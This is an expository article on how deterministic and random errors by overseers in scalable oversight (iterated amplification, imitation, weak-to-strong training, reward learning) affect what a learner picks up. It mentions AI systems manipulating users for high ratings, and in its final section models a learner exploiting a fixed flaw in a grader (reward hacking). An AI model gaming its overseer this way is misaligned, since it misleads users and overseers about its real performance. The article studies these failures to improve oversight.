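# Deterministic and Non-Deterministic Overseers in Scalable Oversight

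## What an overseer does, and two ways it can fail

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily perform or check. Almost every machine-learning system needs a person or a program to supply a training signal, which measures how well the system did. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) grades tasks by how hard it is to produce that signal. A short program can keep score in a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph or judge how well an AI system did something simple. But nobody can confidently judge the plan for a complicated transit system or every detail of the security of a large computer network.

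Developers who lack a good signal tend to settle for a proxy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to measure and partly correlates with long-term benefit to society. A system that optimizes hard enough for reported satisfaction may maintain false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Scalable oversight aims to provide a better signal than either the proxy or one unaided person could give.

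Every such scheme has an overseer and a learner. The *overseer* answers questions or judges answers; it can be a person, a model, or a person working with models. The *learner* is the model that trains on the overseer's answers or scores. It matters how many mistakes the overseer makes, and also whether it would repeat a mistake if asked the same question again. An error rate doesn't measure this repetition, which greatly affects what the learner learns and which fixes are worth making.

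### Splitting a question, splitting a judgement

*Factored cognition* means answering a hard question by splitting it into small questions, which separate workers answer without seeing the whole. OpenAI illustrates the idea with network security. The task "defend a collection of servers and routers" splits into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Each of those splits further, down to questions such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that people can see how a task breaks into clear smaller parts and can do the smallest parts themselves.

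*Factored evaluation* applies the same splitting to a judgement. The learner has already produced an answer, such as a complete defence plan, and the overseer has to decide whether it is good. One worker checks whether the plan covers the routers. Another checks whether a log line cited in the plan supports the claim attached to it. Someone else combines the verdicts, again without seeing the whole plan.

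Whether the overseer answers questions or judges answers affects how the learner trains. A learner can copy an overseer's answers, so factored cognition goes naturally with imitation. Factored evaluation gives the learner only a score to raise, so it goes naturally with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and shifts towards whatever earns reward. An overseer that answers receives only a question, while one that judges also receives the learner's proposed answer.

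### One round of iterated distillation and amplification

*Iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA) turns this into a training scheme. *Amplification* lets an overseer call copies of the current learner, so that together they can handle harder questions than either could alone. *Distillation* trains one fast model to imitate that slow team or to do what the team rewards. The new model then joins the next team, making it a little stronger, and the two steps repeat.

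Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure in detail. Call the human expert H and the learner X.

1. A question Q comes in. H asks a subquestion that would help, X answers it, H asks another, and after a fixed number of these H writes an answer to Q. The program records every decision that H made.
2. A second model, the *human predictor* H′, learns from these records to pick subquestions and write final answers as H would.
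3. H′ takes H's place. Together with X it answers a great many more questions, and the program stores each question with its answer.
4. X trains on the stored pairs by supervised learning: it learns to predict the team's answer from the question alone.

The four processes run side by side, so describing them in "rounds" is mostly a simplification. At the start, X answers at random, its subanswers are useless, and H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns from these as well, and the process repeats. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The human predictor saves human labour. The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. Plain supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples,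 while learning how to split the problems took only tens of thousands.

This is distillation by imitation, the only kind that Christiano and colleagues tried. They suspected that many important applications would instead involve learning a reward function from the amplified team, then training X to maximise it. Under this distillation by reward, X writes an answer to Q, the team (or a model that predicts the team's scores) scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) bases a research programme on the same two steps, with a user's feedback in place of the amplified team's.

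In both versions the overseer is the whole team, and it can fail at any step. H may ask a useless subquestion or combine good subanswers badly, X may return a bad subanswer, and H′ may mispredict H. The 2018 experiments provide little evidence about human errors in H's role, because H was a hand-coded algorithm that split each problem in a prescribed way. They left open how a fallible H would affect X.

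### Where the question comes from

In October 2016, Paul Christiano modelled an unreliable agent as one that, on any input, behaves well with probability 1 − ε and like an adversary with a small probability ε. He needed this assumption for *reliability amplification*, which combines several agents that each fail rarely and at random into one that fails even less often. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, later questioned the assumption. He pointed out that there may be questions on which the agent is very likely to fail, and that reliability amplification would make failure even more likely on those questions.

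In 2019, Richard Möhn started a project devoted to overseer failure. *Announcing the Farlamp project* sets out his plan to rebuild the code of the 2018 experiments for reinforcement learning, introduce overseer failures and measure the overall failure rate. He wanted to find out whether IDA needs explicit reliability amplification in all cases. Christiano funded the work. Möhn ran some first experiments with a tiny model trained by imitation, and left alignment research in 2020.

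### The two models

Shah's objection concerns how failures spread over inputs, so it helps to write the overseer as a map from inputs to probability distributions over outputs. Give the overseer an input x, and it draws an output from the distribution that belongs to x. Some outputs are acceptable for x and the rest are wrong. For a yes-or-no verdict only one is acceptable; for a numerical score, one might accept anything within some tolerance of the right value. Then define

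e(x) = the probability that the overseer's output on x is wrong

ε = E[e(x)], the average of e(x) over the inputs that the overseer receives.

The function e(x) describes only the overseer, but the number ε also depends on which inputs the overseer receives, so ε can change when the questions change even if the overseer stays the same.

A *deterministic overseer* gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. It assigns all the probability for x to one output, so e(x) is either 0 or 1, and ε is the share of inputs on which the overseer is wrong. If it is wrong on an input, it makes the same error each time that input appears. These are *fixed errors*.

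A *non-deterministic overseer* draws a new output each time it judges an input. It makes *random errors*, which a fresh judgement of the same input would probably not repeat. In the simplest model, the probability of error is e(x) = ε for every input x, so the overseer could judge any input rightly or wrongly. This model formalizes Christiano's lottery, while the deterministic overseer is the extreme case of Shah's worry.

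Learning theorists drew a similar distinction decades ago in the study of *query learning*, where an algorithm picks examples and asks a teacher to classify them. Angluin and Slonim, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, describe a model of Sakakibara's in which each query has an independent chance of a wrong answer, so the learner can reach any desired level of confidence by repeating the query. They contrast this with a teacher who does not know the answer, however many times the learner asks. The field calls these two cases *non-persistent* and *persistent*. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* (2021) defines errors as persistent if the same query always gets the same answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) uses "permanently faulty" as a synonym for persistent.

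*The Complexity of Learning Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (2018) notes that assuming a persistent teacher amounts in practice to never asking the same query twice, since the system could gain nothing by repeating it. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can look odd.

### Asking twice

Repeating a query may be pointless for a learner, but it is a good way to find out which kind of overseer one has. Suppose the overseer judges x twice, and the two draws are independent once x is given. Both are wrong with probability e(x) · e(x). Averaging over inputs,

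P(both wrong) = E[e(x)²].

For a deterministic overseer, e(x) is always 0 or 1, so e(x)² = e(x) and E[e(x)²] = E[e(x)] = ε. If it judges an input wrongly the first time, it does so again the second time. For the overseer with e(x) = ε on every input, E[e(x)²] = ε². At an error rate of 1%, the deterministic overseer gets both judgements wrong on one input in a hundred, and the other overseer does so on one in ten thousand.

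For anything in between, the definition of variance gives

E[e(x)²] = ε² + Var e(x),

and dividing by ε gives the chance of a second failure after a first:

P(second wrong | first wrong) = ε + Var e(x) / ε.

Because e(x) is at most 1, e(x)² is at most e(x). The probability that both judgements are wrong therefore lies between ε² and ε, and the two models give these two extremes.

The mathematics comes from software engineers who wanted to know how far to trust *N-version programming*, in which several teams independently write the same program, all the versions run at once, and the majority output is used. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, let the probability of failure vary from input to input. They proved that the versions fail independently only if this probability is the same for every input that occurs in use. Popov and Littlewood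 (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, derive both formulas concisely.

Littlewood and Rushby (2009) explain the reason in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Seeing one version fail strengthens the belief that the input is difficult, and so raises the chance that the other version fails too. Two channels that each fail once in a thousand times therefore do not make a system that fails once in a million. They also cite a series of careful experiments in which separately written versions did not fail independently.

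Now take an overseer that is always wrong on 4% of inputs and wrong 1% of the time on the other 96%.

ε = 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0496

E[e(x)²] = 0.04 × 1² + 0.96 × 0.01² = 0.040096

P(second wrong | first wrong) = 0.040096 / 0.0496 ≈ 0.81

The error rate is 4.96%, and a second judgement repeats a failure about 81% of the time. Most of these repeated failures come from the stubborn 4% of inputs, which account for four in five first failures. The table compares this overseer with three others that have the same ε. Each overseer judges 10,000 inputs twice.

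| Overseer | Wrong the first time | Wrong both times | Chance that a failure repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: always wrong on 4.96% of inputs | 496 | 496 | 100% |
| Mixed: always wrong on 4%, wrong 1% of the time on the rest | 496 | 401 | 81% |
| Coin-tossing: wrong half the time on 9.92% of inputs, never on the rest | 496 | 248 | 50% |
| Uniform: wrong 4.96% of the time on every input | 496 | 25 | 5% |

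The four overseers look equal in the first column of numbers. The coin-tossing overseer also shows that two judgements per input can't determine what causes a repeat rate of 50%. The overseer could be half reliable on some inputs, or it could make a mix of fixed errors and rare random ones. A third judgement helps distinguish these cases. After two failures on an input, the mixed overseer fails a third time with probability 99.8%, because nearly all the inputs it fails twice are among the 4% it always gets wrong, while the coin-tossing overseer still fails half the time.

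The analysis so far assumes that someone knows which verdicts are wrong. Often nobody does, and one can only count how often repeated judgements of the same input disagree. On a yes-or-no question, two judgements of x disagree with probability 2e(x)(1 − e(x)), which averages 2(ε − E[e(x)²]) across inputs. For the mixed overseer, this average is 1.9%. An analyst who saw this figure and assumed that errors were equally likely on every input would estimate an error rate of just under 1%, about a fifth of the true rate. A deterministic overseer never disagrees with itself, however many errors it makes.

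### Repeating, being right, and clustering

People easily confuse three questions: whether an overseer gives the same output each time it sees the same input, whether that output is right, and whether its errors cluster on inputs that one could recognise.

An overseer that approves everything is perfectly repeatable but useless. Conversely, someone asked to name a prime number below a hundred may give a different correct answer each time, so e(x) = 0 without any determinism. An overseer asked about a subject it knows nothing about may give a new wrong answer every time. Then e(x) = 1, and the repeat test shows every failure recurring although no output does, because it measures repeated failure. With yes-or-no verdicts, repeated failure is the same as repeated output, because there is only one way to be wrong. With free-text answers, wrong answers can differ, and two that contradict each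 other at least hint that something is wrong.

Failures can be fixed without being clustered. Angluin and Slonim assume a teacher who tosses a biased coin once for every possible question and, if it lands heads, always answers "I don't know" to that question. No description short of a complete list would pick out these failures. They are also mild, because the learner misses some information but hears nothing false. Angluin and Slonim concede that it may seem unrealistic for a teacher to fail uniformly at random, and they suggest that a real one might be less certain about cases close to the border of the concept. They set that idea aside because a general definition of "close to the border" is hard to find and harder to work with, while randomly flawed teachers are tractable.

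Errors can also cluster in one kind of question without recurring on the same questions each time. A judge who is careless with arithmetic will get some arithmetic questions wrong today and different ones tomorrow. Anyone can predict that this judge's errors will be in arithmetic, and a second look would catch many of them.

The distinction matters because a learner has access only to a finite set of outputs, not to e(x). It can learn something from a pattern in those outputs that it couldn't learn from scattered, isolated mistakes.

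### When each input gets one judgement

Many training sets contain each input only once. The overseer then never judges the same input again, and whether it would have repeated an error can become irrelevant.

A non-deterministic overseer might err with probability ε on each judgement, independently of everything else. A deterministic overseer might instead look up each output in a fixed table. Someone filled in the table beforehand by tossing, for every possible input, a coin that lands on "wrong" with probability ε.

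Suppose both overseers receive the same m distinct inputs, once each. Any particular pattern of k wrong outputs and m − k right ones has probability ε^k (1 − ε)^(m−k) under the first overseer. It has the same probability under the second, because each entry in the table came from its own toss and no entry is used twice. As long as the two overseers also choose *which* wrong output to give in the same way, their training sets have the same distribution. No statistic computed from the data can then distinguish them, and there is no reason to expect a learner trained on one to differ from a learner trained on the other.

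Jackson, Shamir and Shwartzman (2001), in *Learning with Queries Corrupted by Classification Noise*, make the corresponding point for learning algorithms. An algorithm that copes with independent noise also copes with persistent noise if its sample has a negligible chance of containing any input twice. Drawing inputs roughly uniformly from an exponentially large set is enough to meet this condition. Among a million random 64-bit strings, the chance of a repeat is about three in a hundred million. Theorists still treat persistent noise as a random function fixed in advance, as *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) does.

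One difference remains, but it matters only in proofs. With independent noise, enough data will average the errors out to any degree of confidence. The table might, by bad luck, be wrong in every entry, and then no amount of data would help. For inputs of n bits and a noise rate of η, Jackson and colleagues put the probability of that at η raised to the power 2^n. This is greater than zero, so a careful theorem has to allow for it.

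The argument depends heavily on the tosses being separate. If a deterministic overseer is wrong on every question about dates, its table has a pattern that a learner can absorb. The damage comes from that pattern, and determinism adds nothing to it. An overseer that is always wrong on the same arbitrary half of all date questions still produces training data that match those from one that is wrong half the time on any date question, provided each question is judged once. Someone who has the right answers can therefore use single judgements to see where the errors concentrate, but not whether they would recur.

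### What counts as the same input

So far "the same input" has passed as if its meaning were plain. It isn't, and the classification of an overseer depends on it.

Let z be everything other than the question x that might affect the overseer's output, such as which judge is on duty, the state of a random-number generator, or what came earlier in the session. If we describe z fully enough, nearly any overseer is deterministic, because x and z together determine the output. If we leave z out, e(x) is the share of circumstances in which the overseer gets x wrong. Neither description is more correct, but for someone who plans to repeat a judgement, the useful one leaves out only the parts of z that will be resampled each time.

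The judge's identity is the clearest case, and Eckhardt and Lee built their model on its software equivalent. Each program in their pool is deterministic and always fails on its own set of inputs. The only randomness is in which program is drawn, so the failure probability for an input x is the proportion of the pool that gets x wrong. Human judges with firm opinions can be modelled the same way. Suppose each member of a large panel is wrong on 5% of inputs, independently of the other members. Asking the same judge twice gives two wrong verdicts on 5% of inputs, while asking a different judge the second time reduces that to 0.25%. If all the members are instead wrong on the same inputs, switching judges makes no difference.

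The second judge might also come from a different pool, with different training. The chance that both are wrong is then the product of the two average error rates plus the covariance of the two failure probabilities, as Popov and Littlewood show in describing the generalised model. The covariance can be negative, when the inputs that are hard for one pool are easy for the other. Both judges are then wrong together less often than two judges with the same average error rates who fail independently.

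For a language model, the hidden circumstance is often the *seed*, the number that starts the pseudo-random generator used to pick the model's words. Sampling is deterministic if the seed counts as part of the input. If the seed is redrawn each time, e(x) is the share of seeds that lead to a wrong output. Fixing the seed makes verdicts consistent, but it makes every error repeat rather than correcting any.

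The order of the questions works in a similar way. A judge who has just read three very bad answers may approve a mediocre fourth. Shuffling the questions before each session makes this error random, because the mediocre answer will follow different ones next time. If the order is always the same, the error recurs as reliably as one caused by a false belief.

In IDA, the overseer contains the learner, X. Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target, because the team that supplies its training data improves as X does. The same question therefore reaches a different overseer in a late round than in an early one. An error caused by a bad subanswer may recur every time within a round and then disappear once X has learned to answer that subquestion, but an error caused by the way H splits the question has no such reason to disappear.

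## What a learner that imitates the overseer picks up

In distillation by imitation, a language model doesn't commit to a single prediction of the overseer's answer. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training adjusts those probabilities to lower the *log loss*. On one example the log loss is

−log q(y | x),

where x is the question, y is the answer the overseer gave, and q(y | x) is the probability the learner had assigned to that answer. The loss is zero if the learner was certain of y, and it grows without limit as q(y | x) approaches zero.

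Take an overseer that answers yes-or-no questions and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, at random. If the learner puts probability q on the wrong answer, its average loss is

−0.05 log q − 0.95 log(1 − q).

With natural logarithms, the expected loss is 0.240 at q = 1%, 0.199 at q = 5% and 0.292 at q = 20%, with the minimum at exactly 5%. A learner that puts all its probability on the right answer eventually incurs an infinite loss, because the overseer sometimes gives the wrong one.

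The same holds for any overseer. If p(y | x) is the overseer's distribution and q(y | x) is the learner's, the average log loss on x equals the entropy of p plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero only when q and p are identical. The learner can't change the entropy, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence. With enough data and a large enough model, it learns the overseer's whole distribution, including how often the overseer is wrong.

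### Sampling an answer, or taking the likeliest

The learner can turn these probabilities into an answer by sampling, which means drawing one at random according to q. It then fails on x with probability e(x), just as the overseer does. On 10,000 questions, the overseer with a 5% error rate makes about 500 mistakes, and so does the learner, though mostly on different questions.

If the learner always gives its most probable answer, it makes no mistakes on these questions, because the right answer has probability 95% on every one. For yes-or-no questions, this rule removes every error with e(x) below one half. Many systems take a middle course and sharpen the distribution before sampling, using a setting called the *temperature*. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales, which reduces a 5% chance of error to about 0.3%.

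Always giving the most probable answer can also raise the error rate. Suppose the overseer gets questions about dates wrong 60% of the time and everything else right, and one question in twelve is about dates. Its overall error rate is again 5%. A learner that samples its answers has the same error rate, but one that always gives its most probable answer gets every date question wrong, so its error rate is 8.3%.

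Free-text answers complicate the threshold of one half. The right answer only has to be more probable than any single wrong one, so it can be the most probable output at 30% if the wrong answers are scattered. The right answer can also be split across several wordings. If an overseer expresses it in ten wordings, each with probability 6%, and gives one particular wrong answer the other 40% of the time, the wrong answer is the most probable output even though e(x) is only 40%.

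### Fixed errors, with and without a pattern

A learner that perfectly matched a deterministic overseer would give the same answer whether it sampled or chose the most likely answer. Any error it copied from the overseer would have probability 1, so sharpening the learner's distribution couldn't remove it.

Whether the learner learns the overseer's errors depends on their pattern. Suppose the overseer is wrong on 5% of questions, specifically those about dates before 1900. A language model can easily recognise such questions and learn to answer them as the overseer does, so it also gives wrong answers to new questions of this kind that the overseer never saw. Its log loss can fall to zero despite these errors, so a low training loss shows that the overseer is predictable but not that it is right.

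If the 5% of answers that the overseer gets wrong are scattered arbitrarily, the learner can't tell them from random errors, so its best prediction on every new question gives the wrong answer a 5% probability. Always choosing the most likely answer then removes all the errors. This table shows the learner's error rate on new yes-or-no questions, assuming ample data and no memorising.

| Overseer, wrong on 5% of questions overall | Learner samples | Learner gives its likeliest answer |
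|---|---|---|
| Random: wrong 5% of the time on every question | 5% | 0% |
| Random: wrong 60% of the time on a recognisable twelfth of questions | 5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed: always wrong on a recognisable twentieth of questions | 5% | 5% |
| Fixed: always wrong on an arbitrary twentieth of questions | 5% | 0% |

Grading these learners by how often they agree with the overseer would rank them badly, though a developer who has no right answers to compare with may be tempted to do it. The learner that has copied every fixed error agrees with its overseer 100% of the time, while a learner that makes no mistakes agrees only 95% of the time, because it disagrees on the questions the overseer got wrong.

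A learner can also *memorise* the training questions, storing individual answers instead of a general rule. A nearest-neighbour classifier is the purest example, because it answers each question by finding the most similar one in the training data and copying its answer. It therefore repeats all the overseer's mistakes on the questions it trained on. If similar questions have the same right answer and the overseer's errors are scattered, it also copies a neighbour's mistake 5% of the time on new questions, so it doesn't benefit from the errors having no pattern.

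The learner can instead use *smoothing*, here by taking a majority vote among the three nearest training questions. On a new question, the vote is wrong only if at least two of the three have wrong answers, which happens 0.7% of the time, or 0.1% with a vote among five. The vote also corrects most of the wrong answers in the training data. A question with a wrong answer keeps it only if at least one of its two neighbours is also wrong, which has a probability of just under 10%. Large neural networks can either memorise or smooth, and how far they memorise depends on their size and on how often they see each example. If a deterministic overseer makes scattered errors, longer training may therefore turn a learner that ignores them into one that reproduces them.

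### How many demonstrations imitation needs

With limited data, it also matters how quickly a learner can learn to predict the overseer's actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that this differs between deterministic and non-deterministic overseers. The paper studies tasks with many steps, such as making a simulated robot walk. A demonstration is a record of one complete run by an expert, and *behaviour cloning* trains the learner to predict the expert's action at each step. The learner succeeds if it earns about as much reward as the expert. The paper's guarantees hold even if the expert is far from optimal, so they also apply to a flawed overseer, but they only ensure that the learner does about as well as that overseer.

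Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses from a finite set Π of rules for acting, one of which is the expert's own. If a rule departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction δ of runs, the chance that n demonstrations all miss the discrepancy is (1 − δ)^n. A single demonstration that shows the discrepancy rules out the candidate, because the rule assigned probability zero to something the expert did. With a million candidate rules, about 370 demonstrations are enough to eliminate, with 99% confidence, every rule that departs from the expert in more than 5% of runs. This number doesn't depend on how many steps a run has.

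If a whole run earns at most R, a surviving rule loses at most Rδ compared with the expert, which gives a bound proportional to

R · log|Π| / n.

When each of T steps can earn one point, R equals T, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given loss grows in proportion to T. In the standard analysis of behaviour cloning, it grew with T². The improvement requires the same rule to govern every step. If the learner has to find a separate rule for each step, the number of demonstrations again grows with T².

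With a non-deterministic expert, one surprising action no longer rules anything out. The learner has to estimate frequencies, and it takes thousands of judgements to tell an overseer with a 5% error rate from one with 6%. Foster and colleagues prove that when every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed to imitate a stochastic expert must in general grow with T². Runs ten times as long may then need a hundred times as many demonstrations, compared with ten times as many for a deterministic expert. The number grows in proportion to T again under a condition close to *recoverability*, which roughly means that a single bad action loses little reward because the expert could recover from it.

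In *online* imitation, the learner asks what the expert would do in the situations that the learner itself reaches. Foster and colleagues show that, without further assumptions about the set of rules, this can't beat behaviour cloning with log loss for either kind of expert. In their experiments on the robot walker and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall, as a share of total reward, did not grow with the length of the task, which fits the theory. Results on small language-generation tasks were similar but less clear-cut.

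A learner can copy a deterministic overseer from little data, and it can copy the overseer's mistakes just as easily if it can represent them. The much larger data requirement for stochastic experts applies to matching the expert's performance over a long run. A learner that only needs the majority answer to a yes-or-no question can use much less data, as with the five neighbours.

### The 2018 amplification system

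In IDA, the overseer being imitated contains a copy of the imitator. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this *imitative amplification*. In the system that Christiano and colleagues built, H′ imitates H, and X imitates the team of H′ and copies of X. An error may start with H, H′ or X, and X trains on it with no way to identify its source.

Computing powers of a permutation shows how the team works. A permutation σ rearranges up to 64 items, and the task is to find where item x ends up after k rearrangements. To find where x ends up after 2k, H asks X where x goes after k rearrangements, then where the resulting item goes after another k. H gets the correct answer for a single rearrangement directly, without X. Suppose X samples its answers and errs at random 5% of the time, and the coordinator errs another 5% of the time. The team's answer to a two-part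 question depends on three steps, so it will contain an error somewhere about 14% of the time. X then trains on those answers.

The hand-coded H made no such random slips, but it wasn't deterministic on every task. To find the first step on the shortest path between two points in a graph, H gets a candidate from X and then tosses a coin to decide whether to get a second candidate from X or pick a random neighbour of the starting point. It checks that both candidates are neighbours of the starting point, queries X for the distance from each to the end point, and keeps the closer one. The random neighbour lets H find a better step than X's current answer even when X gives the same bad answer every time. An H′ that always made its most probable choice would lose that coin toss, so taking the most probable answer can hurt when randomness is part of the overseer's method, though it helps when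 randomness is a fault.

Several details of the training affect what X could memorise. The program used each stored pair about ten times before discarding it, while the team kept producing new ones. At full size, there are so many possible permutations that the same question almost never recurs, so X would see only one judgement of each. Christiano and colleagues also ran the team with an average of X's parameters over roughly the last thousand training batches, rather than the latest parameters. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable. It also makes the overseer change slowly, so any flaw it has lasts longer.

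When subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive, H returned a question mark to indicate failure, and X learned to imitate this part of the overseer's behavior too. Christiano and colleagues excluded the question marks when they measured accuracy, because predicting them is easy and doesn't show that X has mastered the task.

The program moved to larger problems whenever X predicted at least 85% of the stored answers correctly. This test measures agreement with the overseer, and it worked because the overseer was nearly always right by then. It would fail if the overseer had a random error rate of 20%. A flawless X would then agree with only 80% of new answers, and the program would never move on unless X memorised some of the errors.

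Christiano and colleagues report that X was always less accurate than the team, which they explain by saying that X was learning to imitate the team. This explanation fits their experiments. H split each problem correctly, so the team made few errors of its own that X could smooth out, and the team kept improving as X did, so X always lagged behind. The team was slightly less accurate at a given depth than X was one level shallower, because the team needed several correct answers from X at once. OpenAI described the goal as matching, rather than surpassing, ordinary supervised learning while using less information.

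Imitation doesn't guarantee this ordering, though. In Möhn's experiments with a tiny version of the same system on easy tasks, X learned to be more reliable than the team it was imitating, which he found encouraging. Smoothing out errors that have no learnable pattern would produce this effect, but an experiment this small can't establish the cause. It also provides little evidence about larger models or about errors with a pattern.

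Möhn warned that the setup yielded few insights. His other results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of his mistakes. In a retrospective, *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), he says that the project ran from June 2019 to February 2020 and that he knew less mathematics and machine learning than most young researchers in the field. He also concedes that his results weren't obviously good enough to persuade Christiano to keep funding him. The experiment is best taken as an example of a learner overtaking its overseer, since it provides too little evidence to estimate how often that happens.

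### Strong students of weak supervisors

X started out answering at random, so everything it learned came from the team. A large pretrained language model has learned a great deal before any overseer trains it, which gives it another way to avoid the overseer's errors. If it already represents the difference between true and false answers, it may pick up truth from the labels more easily than the overseer's particular mistakes.

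Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples, trained a much larger model on those labels, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see what it could do at best. Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

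(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only matched the supervisor's 60% would have recovered none of it.

The supervisors in these experiments were deterministic, at least in the two settings where the labelling method is specified. For chess puzzles, the weak model labelled each position at temperature 0, so it always gave its most probable move. For the 22 language tasks, each a choice between two answers, it gave its probabilities instead of a sampled verdict, and a fixed model gives the same probabilities each time. Relabelling the same examples would have produced the same labels, so any improvement had to come from the student failing to reproduce the supervisor's fixed errors.

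Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but the size of the gain varied. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, while those with a supervisor closer to their own size could recover more than 40%. With the same chess supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. Results were worst for reward models trained on ChatGPT's preference data, which usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

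These figures measure only the net change in errors. A student that avoids many of the supervisor's mistakes but adds a few new ones can get the same score as one that avoids fewer and adds none. The figures do show that a capable student doesn't inherit every fixed error, and that on some tasks it inherits most of the resulting loss in accuracy.

Burns and colleagues suspected that the students were partly learning to imitate the supervisor's errors, since they were trained to match its labels. They therefore added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where these contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median gap recovered on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term gives more weight to the student's existing predictions without detecting which labels are wrong, so the gain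 depends on the student already being right where it is confident. For smaller students, the term did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it helped little or did harm.

Later theory links the possible gain to what the student is able to copy. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for regression and under certain assumptions, a strong model beats its weak teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. Squared error gives the geometric intuition. Suppose that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, so that any blend of two of them is also in the set, and that the true function is among them. Training moves the student to the point s of this set that lies nearest to the teacher w. For the true function t, it follows that

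‖s − t‖² ≤ ‖w − t‖² − ‖w − s‖².

The left side is the student's error, the first term on the right is the teacher's error, and the last term is their disagreement. The student doesn't learn the part of the teacher's answers that it can't represent, and this brings it closer to the truth. But if the teacher's function, mistakes included, lies inside the set, the best fit is a perfect copy, so the disagreement and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

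This weakens the hope that larger students will automatically shed more of the teacher's errors, because a more flexible model can represent more of them. The same paper bounds the student's classification error and traces its main limits to the quality of the weak model and the training objective. It also advises against training the strong model for too long, since it then overfits the weak labels. Stopping early may leave the student still smoothing over its overseer's mistakes by following the general rule, before it memorises them.

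## What a learner trained on the overseer's scores does

A learner trained by reward receives scores rather than answers to copy. When Christiano proposed reliability amplification in 2016, he remarked that training by reward already protects somewhat against rare failures. If the overseer fails 1% of the time, the reward function changes by only 0.01, so the learner should still avoid highly undesirable actions. An imitator that samples its answers would reproduce the overseer's failures at the same 1% rate.

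### Why small random errors do little harm

Let r(a) be the score that an action a deserves, between 0 and 1. The overseer gives that score with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε it fails and gives some other score between 0 and 1, whose average f(a) can be as misleading as we like. The expected score is

S(a) = (1 − ε) r(a) + ε f(a).

Call the best action a* and the action with the highest expected score â. Then S(â) ≥ S(a*), and rearranging gives

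r(a*) − r(â) ≤ (ε / (1 − ε)) · (f(â) − f(a*)) ≤ ε / (1 − ε),

because the two values of f differ by at most 1. At an error rate of 1%, a learner that maximises the expected score loses at most 0.0101. The limit is 0.11 at an error rate of 10%, and at 50% it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. With ε at 1%, a worthless action has an expected score of at most 0.01 even if every failure favours it, while an action worth 0.9 has at least 0.891 even if every failure counts against it.

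Yes-or-no verdicts do better still. Suppose the overseer accepts wrong answers with probability ρ₊ and rejects right ones with probability ρ₋. Right answers then earn more than wrong ones by

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

on average, and as long as J is positive the best answer still has the highest expected score. Rad, Filom and colleagues, in *Rate or Fate?*, model training as a kind of natural selection among ways of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, summarise what the model predicts: learning slows in proportion to J, drifts aimlessly when J is zero and goes backwards when J is negative.

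All of this assumes that the overseer is equally likely to fail on every action. If the failure probability depends on the action, a worthless action can get a nearly perfect score. In the example above, it scores higher on average than the good action if the overseer wrongly accepts it more than 89.1% of the time. A low average error rate doesn't rule this out, because the overseer's input includes the learner's answers, which change during training. If the overseer's only error is that it always accepts one particular bad answer out of a million possible answers, its error rate is one in a million while the learner answers uniformly at random, but 100% once the learner gives only that answer.

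The bound also describes only what training eventually favours. If the overseer approves an irreversible action, a later correction to the average cannot undo it. An overseer with a 1% error rate lets through about ten of every thousand destructive proposals it screens. Christiano added that training in practice may never find the exact optimum, so the learner could keep some chance of making a bad decision, and amplification could then make that chance too large.

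The learner receives individual scores and has to average them itself. If the overseer gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time, it accepts a right answer with probability 60% and a wrong one with probability 40%. The learner then needs between thirty and forty judgements of each answer to rank the two correctly with 95% confidence. If the error rate is 1%, a single judgement of each ranks them correctly 98% of the time.

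### Searching for a fixed flaw

If a deterministic overseer accepts a bad answer once, it will accept that answer every time, so the learner gets full reward whenever it repeats the answer. Averaging repeated scores doesn't lower the reward, because every score is 1.

In a simple model of training, it matters little that a flawed answer starts out rare. Each round multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(0.1 × its score) and then rescales. If the flawed answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0.6, its odds grow by about 4% a round. If it starts as one answer in a thousand, it makes up half of all answers after about 170 rounds. If it starts as one in a million, it takes about 350 rounds, which is only twice as long for an answer a thousand times rarer. The growth rate depends on the gap between the scores, so the flaw offers almost no advantage if honest answers come to score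 nearly 1.

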